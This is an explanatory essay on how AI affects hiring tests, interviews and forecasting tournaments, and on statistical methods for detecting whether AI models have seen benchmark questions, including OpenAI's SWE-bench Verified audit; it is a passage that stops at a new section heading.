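Anthropic released the original problem for anyone to try without a time limit, using the chip from version 2. The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a public leaderboard for it, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists results for several later models. The table combines these results with Hume's figures. Fewer cycles are better.

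| Model | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session, about equal to the best person in 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours on Anthropic's testing software | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours on an improved version of that software | 1,363 |
| GLM 5.2 | One 3-hour run | 1,990 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run | 1,378 |
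| Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run | 999 |

In four hours, the time the first applicants had, Fable 5 produced a solution that took 27 per cent fewer cycles than the one Opus 4.5 had reached in many hours. Paradigm warns that each result comes from a single run that others may not be able to repeat. Later models may also have been trained on other people's solutions. People began to publish these soon after the release, including one from February 2026 that reached 1,218 cycles.

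It isn't clear whether Fable 5 has overtaken the best human solution. Anthropic describes that solution as "substantially better" than the Claude scores it lists, the best of which is 1,363, but has not published its score. This hardly matters for hiring, because applicants have two or four hours and the models passed the best two-hour human result in 2025.

There seem to be no public scores for the puzzles in version 3. Hume reports only that Opus 4.5 failed them, and much stronger models have appeared since. His earlier tests are a reason for caution. In 2023 he also wrote a live interview question meant to require more problem-solving than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic was still using the question when he described it in 2026, because its other live questions were no harder for AI. Such a question presumably now works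 only if the interviewer can stop candidates from using AI.

### Interviews that supply AI

Other employers changed the interview instead of the problem. *Meta to Permit AI Use by Candidates in Interviews* (Ahmad, 2025) reported in July 2025 that Meta would let candidates use AI helpers. *Google diz que fluência em IA agora é exigida em vagas* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google now requires AI fluency for software engineering jobs and is trying out its own model, Gemini, in coding interviews.

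The main argument for letting candidates use AI is that the test then resembles the job. In *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, Demir (2026) argues that employers who expect engineers to work with AI should test how well they do it. Someone can generate a feature quickly and still misunderstand its purpose, so he wants interviewers to look at how candidates check the code, how they respond when it fails and whether they take responsibility for it. Employers are divided. Demir cites a 2026 survey by the interview software company CoderPad in which 34 per cent of hiring leaders did not allow AI, though these employers are CoderPad's customers and may not be typical.

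An interview that allows AI is also fairer in one respect if the employer gives every candidate the same model, because nobody gains from breaking a rule or paying for a better subscription.

But allowing AI doesn't by itself make the score informative. If the interviewer marks only the finished program, the interview has the same problem as Hume's first test. The interviewer has to mark something else, such as the candidate's decisions along the way. Suppose a model writes a shop's refund system, and the code passes all its tests but refunds the delivery charge twice when a customer returns two items. The interviewer can ask the candidate to check whether the code is right. A current model might well find the mistake too, so the employer would have to try the exercise on one first.

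Judging how somebody works also makes the score depend on the interviewer's opinion again, which counting clock cycles avoids. One interviewer may admire a candidate for accepting good code at once, while another may think it careless. Having two interviewers mark the same recording separately would at least show how much they disagree.

### Interviews that keep AI out

The trading firm Jane Street has kept AI out of most of its interviews, even though most of its engineers use it every day. In a traditional round, a candidate works through and discusses a programming problem with one or two interviewers. Jane Street's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, from November 2026, explains that the firm wants people with good instincts for building software and that "we don't feel like we need an LLM to evaluate that".

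It also points out that not everyone has had much practice with AI tools. If two equally good engineers get different scores because one has spent a year with a coding agent, the difference is noise to an employer who can teach those tools in a few weeks, but it matters if the skill takes years to learn or the employer needs someone who can start immediately.

Another advantage of an interview without AI is that new models don't make its questions obsolete, so the interviewer can use the same problem next year and compare the two groups of candidates. This depends on keeping AI out, which is easier on site than on a video call. Follow-up questions also make borrowed answers less useful, as they do in an oral exam.

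In-person interviews take much more staff time. Interviewing 1,000 applicants for an hour each, with one interviewer, takes 1,000 hours, compared with about 80 hours for Hume's two weeks of design work. Candidates may also have to travel. In-person interviews therefore make more sense for a shortlist than as a first filter, so a large employer still needs a way to choose the shortlist. If it uses a take-home test on which AI does well, many good applicants may never reach the interview.

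The best argument against keeping AI out of interviews is that they may then measure a skill that matters less than it used to. Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, writes in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026) that he stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. He says they used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success, but thinks that testing someone on a small programming task now makes as little sense as testing them on assembly, a much older and more laborious way of writing code. On his teams, he has seen fairly new engineers overtake people who are probably better coders.

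Jane Street accepts part of this. Since the summer of 2026 it has been trying out additional rounds for campus candidates that involve less coding and more designing, checking the quality and purpose of code, and using AI to write it. A firm that runs both kinds of round learns what a candidate can do alone and with AI. It doesn't have to decide in advance which matters more, but it does have to decide what to do with someone who is good at only one.

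### Which scores predict good work?

All these formats are meant to predict how well someone will do the job, so the natural check is to compare scores with later performance. The Freelancer.com study compared tailoring scores with customers' ratings for 8,185 hires before ChatGPT's release and 1,659 after it. One customer's rating of a small coding job is a crude measure, but it comes from the person who paid for the work.

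There is much less evidence for the redesigned tests. Hume calls the first version predictive and gives one main example, a man who scored far above everyone else and, soon after he started, found a way around a software fault that was holding up a launch. He reports that puzzle scores "correlate well" with the quality of applicants' past work, though he gives no figure, and that one of his most capable colleagues beat every applicant so far. These signs are encouraging, but an employer can read about past work on a CV, and the first test was most valuable for people whose CVs didn't show how good they were.

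Jane Street reports no results for either type of round. It has used the new rounds only since the summer, and many of the campus candidates who took them probably haven't started work yet.

Rieseberg's evidence is that his most successful engineers do well "regardless of how good they are at these tests". That might mean that the tests have stopped working, but he would see something similar if they worked well, because he mostly sees people who passed. Let *r* be the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores and performance follow a bell curve and the employer hires on the score alone, the correlation among those hired is

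*r*ₕ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Suppose *r* is 0.5, which would make the test very useful, and the employer hires the top tenth of applicants. Then *u* is about 0.41 and the correlation among the people hired is only 0.23, which a manager would hardly notice by looking around the office.

An employer would also need scores and performance records for about 150 hires to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that weak at the usual level of statistical significance. Dozens of engineers had been hired through Hume's test by January 2026, but its two versions used different scales, and Version 2 lasted only months. By the time a company has enough hires to check a test like this, a new model may have beaten it and the job may have changed.

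A quicker check is to give each new version of the test to the company's own engineers, whose work it already knows. Hume did this informally with his colleagues. With 40 engineers, the company would usually detect a correlation of about 0.43 or more between test scores and quality of work, so the check would catch a useless test more reliably than it would confirm a fairly good one. If a random half of the engineers used the newest AI model, the company could also measure how much that help changed scores before any applicant took the test.

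## Why do forecasting tournaments let people use AI?

An employer may wait years to find out whether a test picked the right people. The organisers of forecasting tournaments usually find out within months, because they score people's predictions against what happens. Entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by December, and the organisers calculate the scores after December.

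The answer doesn't exist when people make their forecasts, so no chatbot can look it up. Metaculus, a website that hosts many of these tournaments, gave this as one reason for also testing AI models on future events. A chatbot can still suggest a good probability, but the score depends only on the probability a forecaster submits and on what happens. A forecaster who submits the chatbot's number gets the same score as one who reached that number after a week of reading.

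### Scoring a probability

The best-known measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²,

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance. The penalty she expects depends on what she tells the organisers.

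If she says 70 per cent: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If she says 90 per cent: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

More generally, someone who believes *q* and says *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from her own uncertainty and doesn't depend on what she says. The second is zero only if she says what she believes. A scoring rule is called proper if saying what you believe minimizes your expected penalty.

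Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster asked for the chance of rolling a six would average 0.72 by saying 17 per cent, which is about right, but 0.80 by saying 5 per cent. Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is a proper rule. It penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

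A proper scoring rule also gives people a reason to be careful with AI. A confident essay may impress a marker even if it is wrong, but a forecaster who submits a chatbot's overconfident probability will score worse on average. Her best policy is to submit the probability she believes after considering the chatbot's advice.

### What copying earns

Metaculus ranks entrants by comparing them with one another. If *pᵢ* is the probability that forecaster *i* gave to the actual outcome,

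peer score of *i* = 100 × the average of (ln *pᵢ* − ln *pⱼ*) over every other forecaster *j*.

On any question, these scores add up to zero because each one measures how far a forecaster is ahead of or behind the others. If everyone submits the same forecast, everyone scores zero, however good the forecast is.

Copying an AI's forecasts is still worthwhile if other people don't do it. Suppose 100 people enter, and the AI's forecasts score 20 points more per question than each person's unaided forecasts would.

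| Entrants who copy the AI | Average score of a copier | Average score of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −0.2 |
| 50 | +10 | −10 |
| 90 | +2 | −18 |
| 100 | 0 | – |

Although the reward for copying AI shrinks to nothing as more people do it, those who copy still score about 20 points higher than those who don't. Peer scores therefore keep AI users from all looking like excellent forecasters, but they give no one a reason to forecast without AI.

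Metaculus had this problem with copying before chatbots could forecast well. It publishes a Community Prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts and is more accurate than most of them. To stop people from submitting it as their own, Metaculus hides it for the first part of many tournament questions, and sometimes gives extra weight to forecasts made then. This changes the structure of the tournament, but Metaculus can't hide ChatGPT.

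### Whose forecast is it?

Metaculus's general competition rules, last revised in June 2025, let people use AI as long as their submissions reflect "their own decisions and understanding". Bots, programs that forecast automatically, can't win prizes unless a particular contest allows it. For example, Metaculus pays successful bots in its Market Pulse tournaments. In the Metaculus Cup, its most popular tournament for people, bots can compete but not win money.

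These rules spare Metaculus from having to find out who used AI, but it still has to know whether the entrant or the AI made the decision. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70 per cent. One entrant reads its argument, checks the main facts and agrees, while another pastes in the number without reading anything. Only the first has followed the rules, but both get the same score.

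The rules also create a motive to cheat. Someone with a bot good enough to win the Metaculus Cup gets no prize for entering it as a bot, but could win money by submitting its forecasts through a personal account. Metaculus can disqualify anyone it believes has broken the rules, but its best evidence would probably be odd behaviour, such as revising 200 forecasts at four in the morning, which a careful cheat could avoid.

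Metaculus also has to enforce a limit of one entry per person. Tournament prizes are proportional to the square of an entrant's total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. With two accounts, a person could gamble in opposite directions on a few uncertain questions, collect a large prize on the winning account and lose nothing on the other. AI makes it easier to run several accounts that look different, because each can use a different model. Anyone caught entering twice loses all their entries.

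In contests for bots, the problem is instead that people might help the AI. In 2024, Metaculus told bot makers that their personal forecasts must not influence the bot, and that they could not adjust it after previewing its answers to open questions. By spring 2026, bot makers also had to let Metaculus inspect their code, according to Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. An inspector can read a program and run it again, but can't do the same with the reasoning behind a person's forecast.

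### Looking for forecasts or for forecasters

A government department that wants to know the chance of a drought should welcome entrants' use of AI if it improves their forecasts. The department will act on the forecast, so it needs to measure the forecast's accuracy. AI help is irrelevant here in one of the weaker senses, because it may raise the score but doesn't weaken the conclusion that the forecast is good.

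A sponsor who wants to find talented people is in a different position. In late 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, sponsored a three-month contest. The rules (Metaculus, 2025) limited the $10,000 in prizes to undergraduates, required entrants to do their own work, and banned bots, teams and extra accounts. They did not ban asking a chatbot for advice, so the general rules applied, which allow it.

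RAND seems to have been at least as interested in the students as in their forecasts. Metaculus offered to introduce winners to RAND and agreed to share anonymised answers to an entry questionnaire, linked to each person's score, but no individual forecast data. RAND could not tell from the score whether a student had won by submitting a chatbot's numbers or by finding mistakes in its reasoning. It would learn little from meeting a student who had submitted the chatbot's numbers, because it could ask the chatbot itself, but meeting one who had found the mistakes might be very useful.

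The contest also set aside $3,000 for written comments, which judges assessed for qualities such as clarity, substance and usefulness. No future event could show who was right, so the judges faced the same problem as anyone marking an essay written at home. With only a handful of winners, a sponsor could at least interview each about a few of their forecasts before offering a job.

Even a sponsor who cares only about accuracy can lose something if everyone uses the same AI. Such sponsors often average many people's forecasts, which works because different people make different mistakes. If each of *n* forecasts has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, then

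standard deviation of the average's error = *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Suppose 100 people forecast without AI, each is typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Their average forecast is typically off by about 3.3 points. If AI cuts each person's error to 8 points but raises the correlation to 0.8, the average is off by 7.2 points, even though each person forecasts better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, also reports that a weak forecaster whose errors are unusual can add more to a group than a stronger one who duplicates the others.

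### Does AI make people better forecasters?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested this with 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. One assistant had instructions to give high-quality advice, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that would not give or discuss predictions. Both of the more advanced assistants made people 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. Without one question that had an unusually large influence on the results, the gains were 41 per cent for the high-quality assistant and 29 per cent for the overconfident one.

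It's surprising that a deliberately bad adviser helped at all. It may have supplied useful facts or made people think about the question longer, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, because the control group had a chatbot too.

The organisers of a tournament that ranks people need to know whether AI changes the ranking as well as the average score. The best available evidence is a small pilot experiment in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them into teams of three, some with access to an AI model and some without. They discussed live questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on events, and then each person entered a forecast. Afterwards Ming sorted the AI users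 into three groups by how they had worked. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50 per cent earns 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
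| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The AI users averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without AI, but their scores varied widely. The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models alone. Those who used it to confirm a guess would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

Ming also gave everyone tests of reasoning. Higher scores correlated with better forecasts at around 0.45 among people without AI, but at 0.10 or less among AI users. Ming concludes that AI "decouples raw ability from outcome", and that curiosity, intellectual humility and the habit of seeing other people's perspectives matter more for success with AI. If so, a contest that allows AI still measures an ability, but a different one than it would measure without AI.

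The evidence for this is suggestive at best. If ability mattered equally in both groups, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between 0.45 and 0.10 about one time in nine. Even that figure assumes the participants were independent, although they discussed the questions in teams. The people who mostly adopted the AI's answers also did much worse than the AI, which is odd if they were copying it. Ming classified people after watching them work, so the differences between the groups may reflect who was in them more than the method they used. She describes the results as preliminary and is planning a larger study.

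### Bots against professionals

How much a contestant can gain by copying an AI depends on how good the AI is. Since 2024, Metaculus has measured how well AIs forecast by running tournaments for bots and giving some of the same questions to a team of professional forecasters. It selects these professionals for their strong records on the site.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports the results for spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast 297 questions and ten professionals forecast 99 of them. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, mostly by taking the median, and did the same for a team of ten bots. It chose those bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that no bot could get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

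On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each gave to what happened. Zero means a tie. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03. When the professionals gave 70 per cent to something that happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it 57 per cent, and a score of −1.25 that they gave it 69.

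Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports that the gap has since shrunk to −0.26.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
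| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so it doesn't prove the teams are equal. The professionals also did better as individuals than the team comparison suggests. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. By summer only four did, and bots took four of the top ten places.

Bot makers could use any public forecast, including those on Metaculus, so Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts while the questions were open. Otherwise, a bot could have matched the professionals by copying them, and a score near zero would not have shown how well AI can forecast. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, and had three days for each question, compared with 90 minutes for the bots.

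In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If Metaculus' professionals do the same, these results compare bots with people who use AI, and people working without it might do worse.

De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. The company's bot read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

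### What near parity does to a human ranking

In 2024, someone who copied a bot would have scored well below a professional. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville warns that tournament placings are weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Still, a beginner who copied the leading bot's forecasts by hand would have looked like an exceptionally talented newcomer in the ranking.

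The best bots belong to specialist companies and dedicated hobbyists, so most entrants can't copy them. But that protection may not last. Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

An ordinary model can already beat most entrants just by answering every question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3 per cent. Among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, it also came 33rd, which is below average. Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their scores and gives zero for a skipped question, so a fairly good forecaster who answers every question can overtake a better one who lacks the time to do so. Answering everything used to take effort and was perhaps a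 sign of commitment, but AI makes it easy.

Near parity also makes it harder to identify the people who are better than AI. In the second quarter of 2025, about 35 questions would usually have been enough to detect the professionals' lead over AI. With the smaller lead of spring 2026, and as much luck as there was in that season's scores, it would take about 1,650. Few people will answer that many questions. If most contestants copy good bots and a few can improve on them slightly, luck will mostly determine how the leaders rank in a normal tournament.

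### Measuring what people add

One possible solution is to give everyone the same help and score only how much they improve on it. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, comes close to this on some questions by showing forecasters the current price from a prediction market or the current forecast from a site like Metaculus. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past tournaments.

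Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, a limitation that the Institute partly acknowledges. It also notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices the model was shown. A model could get a respectable score by copying those prices instead of forecasting.

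In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how respectable the score is on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50 per cent earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Forecaster, on questions with a market price | Points |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
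| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

Most of the baseline models' apparent skill on these questions therefore comes from the price, and they would score better if they submitted it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. He recommends that the leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, so that readers can see how much each forecaster adds.

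The organiser of a contest for people could do the same with AI. Before each question opens, the organiser would publish a good model's forecast, and then score each entrant by 100 × ln(*p* / *p*ₐ), where *p* is the entrant's probability for what happened and *p*ₐ is the model's. The rule is still proper, because entrants can't change the model's forecast. Copying the model scores zero on every question, the same as skipping it, so having a machine answer everything gives no advantage.

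As with the Rice University assignment, an entrant with a better model than the organiser's gets credit for the difference. This scoring also can't reduce luck, so a sponsor looking for talent would need results from several tournaments before trusting a small positive score.

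## Can testers detect that a model has already seen the questions?

Unlike forecasting tests, most tests of AI models ask questions whose answers already exist. Developers compare models using standard sets of questions called benchmarks, and benchmark makers often put the questions and answers online so that other people can check the results. This makes contamination, or a model's exposure to the answers, hard to avoid.

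### How answers reach a model

Most simply, a model has seen the questions because its training data contains exact copies of them. A developer collects billions of web pages, some of which contain the benchmark, and the filter meant to remove those pages misses a few. People can also leak questions by typing them into a chatbot whose developer later trains on the conversations.

A model may have trained on a reworded or translated copy of the test questions rather than the originals. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) reports that training on translated questions can raise a model's score on the English originals, and that existing detection methods miss this.

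Training on similar tasks is harder to classify. GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, comes with a separate set of practice questions, and the developers of OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, openly used them in training. This isn't dishonest, but the resulting score is better evidence of skill at problems of that type than at mathematics in general. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test.

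Most leaks of test questions into training data are a by-product of training on the web. A developer commits misconduct by deliberately training on the test questions, or by publishing a score it knows is inflated without saying so. Cheng and colleagues think that companies seldom train directly on test questions, because they want models that do well on other things too. An accidental leak distorts the score as much as a deliberate one, but it is easier to detect because nobody has tried to hide it.

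### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for a run of consecutive words from each question. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched OLMo 2's training data for questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A 15-word run from the middle of the problem appeared in the data for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough (53 per cent). With 25-word runs, the figure was 77 of 219 (35 per cent).

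The tester has to choose how long a run to look for. Searching for short runs produces false alarms, because maths problems share stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which appears 6,519 times in the same data. Searching for long runs misses reworded questions. Even a real match doesn't show how much the model gained. According to Cheng and colleagues, copies that appear early in training raise a model's score at first but the effect fades, while later copies affect the final score more. Most developers keep their training data secret, so usually only they can do the search.

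Some benchmark makers add a unique sequence of characters, called a canary string, to their files so that developers can delete any document containing it from their training data. If a model can recite the string, its training data almost certainly included the file or a copy of it, and a tester can check this without special access. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* that canary strings don't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. They also fail when someone copies a question onto a forum without the string.

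A newer method, *DyePack* by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, hides the marker among the questions. It mixes specially marked items into the test file, with randomly chosen answers that a model can learn only from that file. If a test contains eight kinds of marked item, each with one of four possible answers, a model that has never seen the file would match all eight by luck about once in 65,000 tries. The tester needs only the model's answers, but has to plant the items before publishing the benchmark, so the method can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

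### Testing the model's memory

When the training data are secret and the file has no marker, the tester has to look for signs of memory in the model. Min-K% Prob, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, relies on how predictable the model finds a text, as some detectors of AI-written essays do. The tester needs the probability that the model gives to each word, and then averages the logarithms of the lowest ones:

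Min-K% score = average of ln *p* over the *k* per cent of words that the model finds least likely.

Suppose a question has 20 words and *k* is 10, so only two words count. A model that has never seen the question might give them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, for a score of −3.9. A model that has memorised it might give them 0.3 and 0.5, for a score of −0.9. The reasoning is that most new texts contain a few surprising words and memorised texts contain hardly any.

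Min-K% Prob flags text that contains few words the model rates as unlikely. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it therefore tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. The method also misses some leaks, because it becomes less reliable when the model has seen only a paraphrase, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control false alarms by using the order of the questions. The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and calculates the probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for many random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file will not systematically assign it a higher probability than the random orders.

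Suppose the tester tries 99 random shuffles and the published order scores above all of them. Without exposure, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to come first, so the chance of this result is 1 in 100. More generally, if *b* of *m* shuffles score above the published order, the chance of it ranking at least that high is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

With four shuffles above it, *p* would be 5 in 100, which is much weaker evidence.

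Even a 1 in 100 result is fairly weak evidence if the tester runs many checks. Someone who tests 20 clean models on ten benchmarks should expect about two false alarms. Reaching one in a million this way would take 999,999 shuffles, so Oren and colleagues devised a shortcut. They cut the benchmark into about 50 blocks, compare the score for each block's published order with the average score for its shuffles, and test whether the published order scores higher overall.

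They tried this on a small model that they had deliberately trained on ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test clearly detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of exposure in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the order test to several other models using multilingual benchmarks, and flagged all but one at a significance threshold of 1 in 1,000.

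The order test works only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard, or are grouped by topic, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The test also misses a model trained on questions that each appeared on a separate web page.

The last of the older methods compares a model's scores on published questions with its scores on newly written ones, and the tester only needs to be able to ask the model questions. GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, produced evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families. However, a model may also score lower on the new questions because they are harder. For example, if a model scores 85 per cent on the old set and 75 on the new one, while a model that predates both sets scores 60 and 58, the older model's drop suggests that the new questions are about two points harder.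 That leaves eight points of the first model's drop unexplained. But with 500 questions in each set, the margin of error on those eight points is also nearly eight, so a tester would need more questions to be confident.

### What recent studies found

The methods above mostly did well in the studies that introduced them, but they have done worse in later tests under more realistic conditions. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three newer methods on 25 models. All three methods need the probabilities that the model gives to words.

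LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signals, including a version of Min-K%, over a whole set of questions and compares the result with that for a similar set the model can't have seen. When no such set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has an AI write one. CoDeC puts one benchmark question before another and checks whether the model predicts the second better. An example should help with unfamiliar material, so if it often makes the predictions worse, the model has probably seen the set before.

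Two of the trials used models with public training data, so the right answers were known. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what a tester would have scored by never flagging anything.

| Method | Correct on Pythia models, out of 32 | Correct on OLMo 2 models, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | 13 (3 could not run) |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |
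| Always answering "not trained on this" | 16 | 15 |

LLM Dataset Inference worked well on the Pythia models, where the comparison texts were of the same kind as the texts being tested. On OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged the practice questions of two benchmarks at all three model sizes. A likely reason is that these questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison. CoDeC flagged every text in the Pythia trial, whether or not the model had trained on it. Across the whole study, which included medical and Polish-language models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 per cent. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace an open record of the training data.

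Anand tested another popular method, which gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can supply the rest. Testers can use it on any model that accepts raw text. To measure false alarms, Anand tried the method on seven models, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American maths competition.

| Share of the problem shown | Flagged for an exact match | Flagged for a close match |
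|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but with 80 per cent of the text showing, exact matching also flagged 6.2 per cent of the 2026 problems, which are newer than any of the models. Many of the problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem. Anand therefore recommends showing at most 60 per cent of a problem and ignoring any question that unrelated models can also complete. After a check against unrelated models, one Qwen model still completed 11 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, while models from other families completed less than 2 per cent. This is quite good evidence that the Qwen model had seen some of them.

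The completion test may also miss many cases in which a model has seen the questions. In earlier research that Anand cites, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems word for word. After the AI company DeepSeek trained that model further on the output of a stronger one, the new version could finish only 2.6 per cent. It may still benefit from having seen the problems, even though it can no longer recite most of them, but Anand says this isn't proven.

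Contamination is harder to detect in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated several of these models and tested ten detection methods. Nearly all the methods did little better than guessing, even where scores had risen substantially.

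### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a model's answers show that it has already seen the questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, and for a time most leading developers reported their scores on it. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores.

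OpenAI had audited 138 tasks (27.6 per cent of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for something that the task description didn't mention. These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model had trouble solving. Still, if nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

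The faulty tasks also helped detect contamination, because a model that gives an answer it couldn't easily have worked out from the question has probably seen it before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

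OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 supplied the key lines of the official fix when given a fragment of a bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

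These examples show that models were exposed to the test material, but not how much this raised their scores or whether there was any misconduct. The bugs come from popular public software, so a model that trains on the current version of that software will be exposed to the fixes even if its developer removes every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

### Answers found during the test

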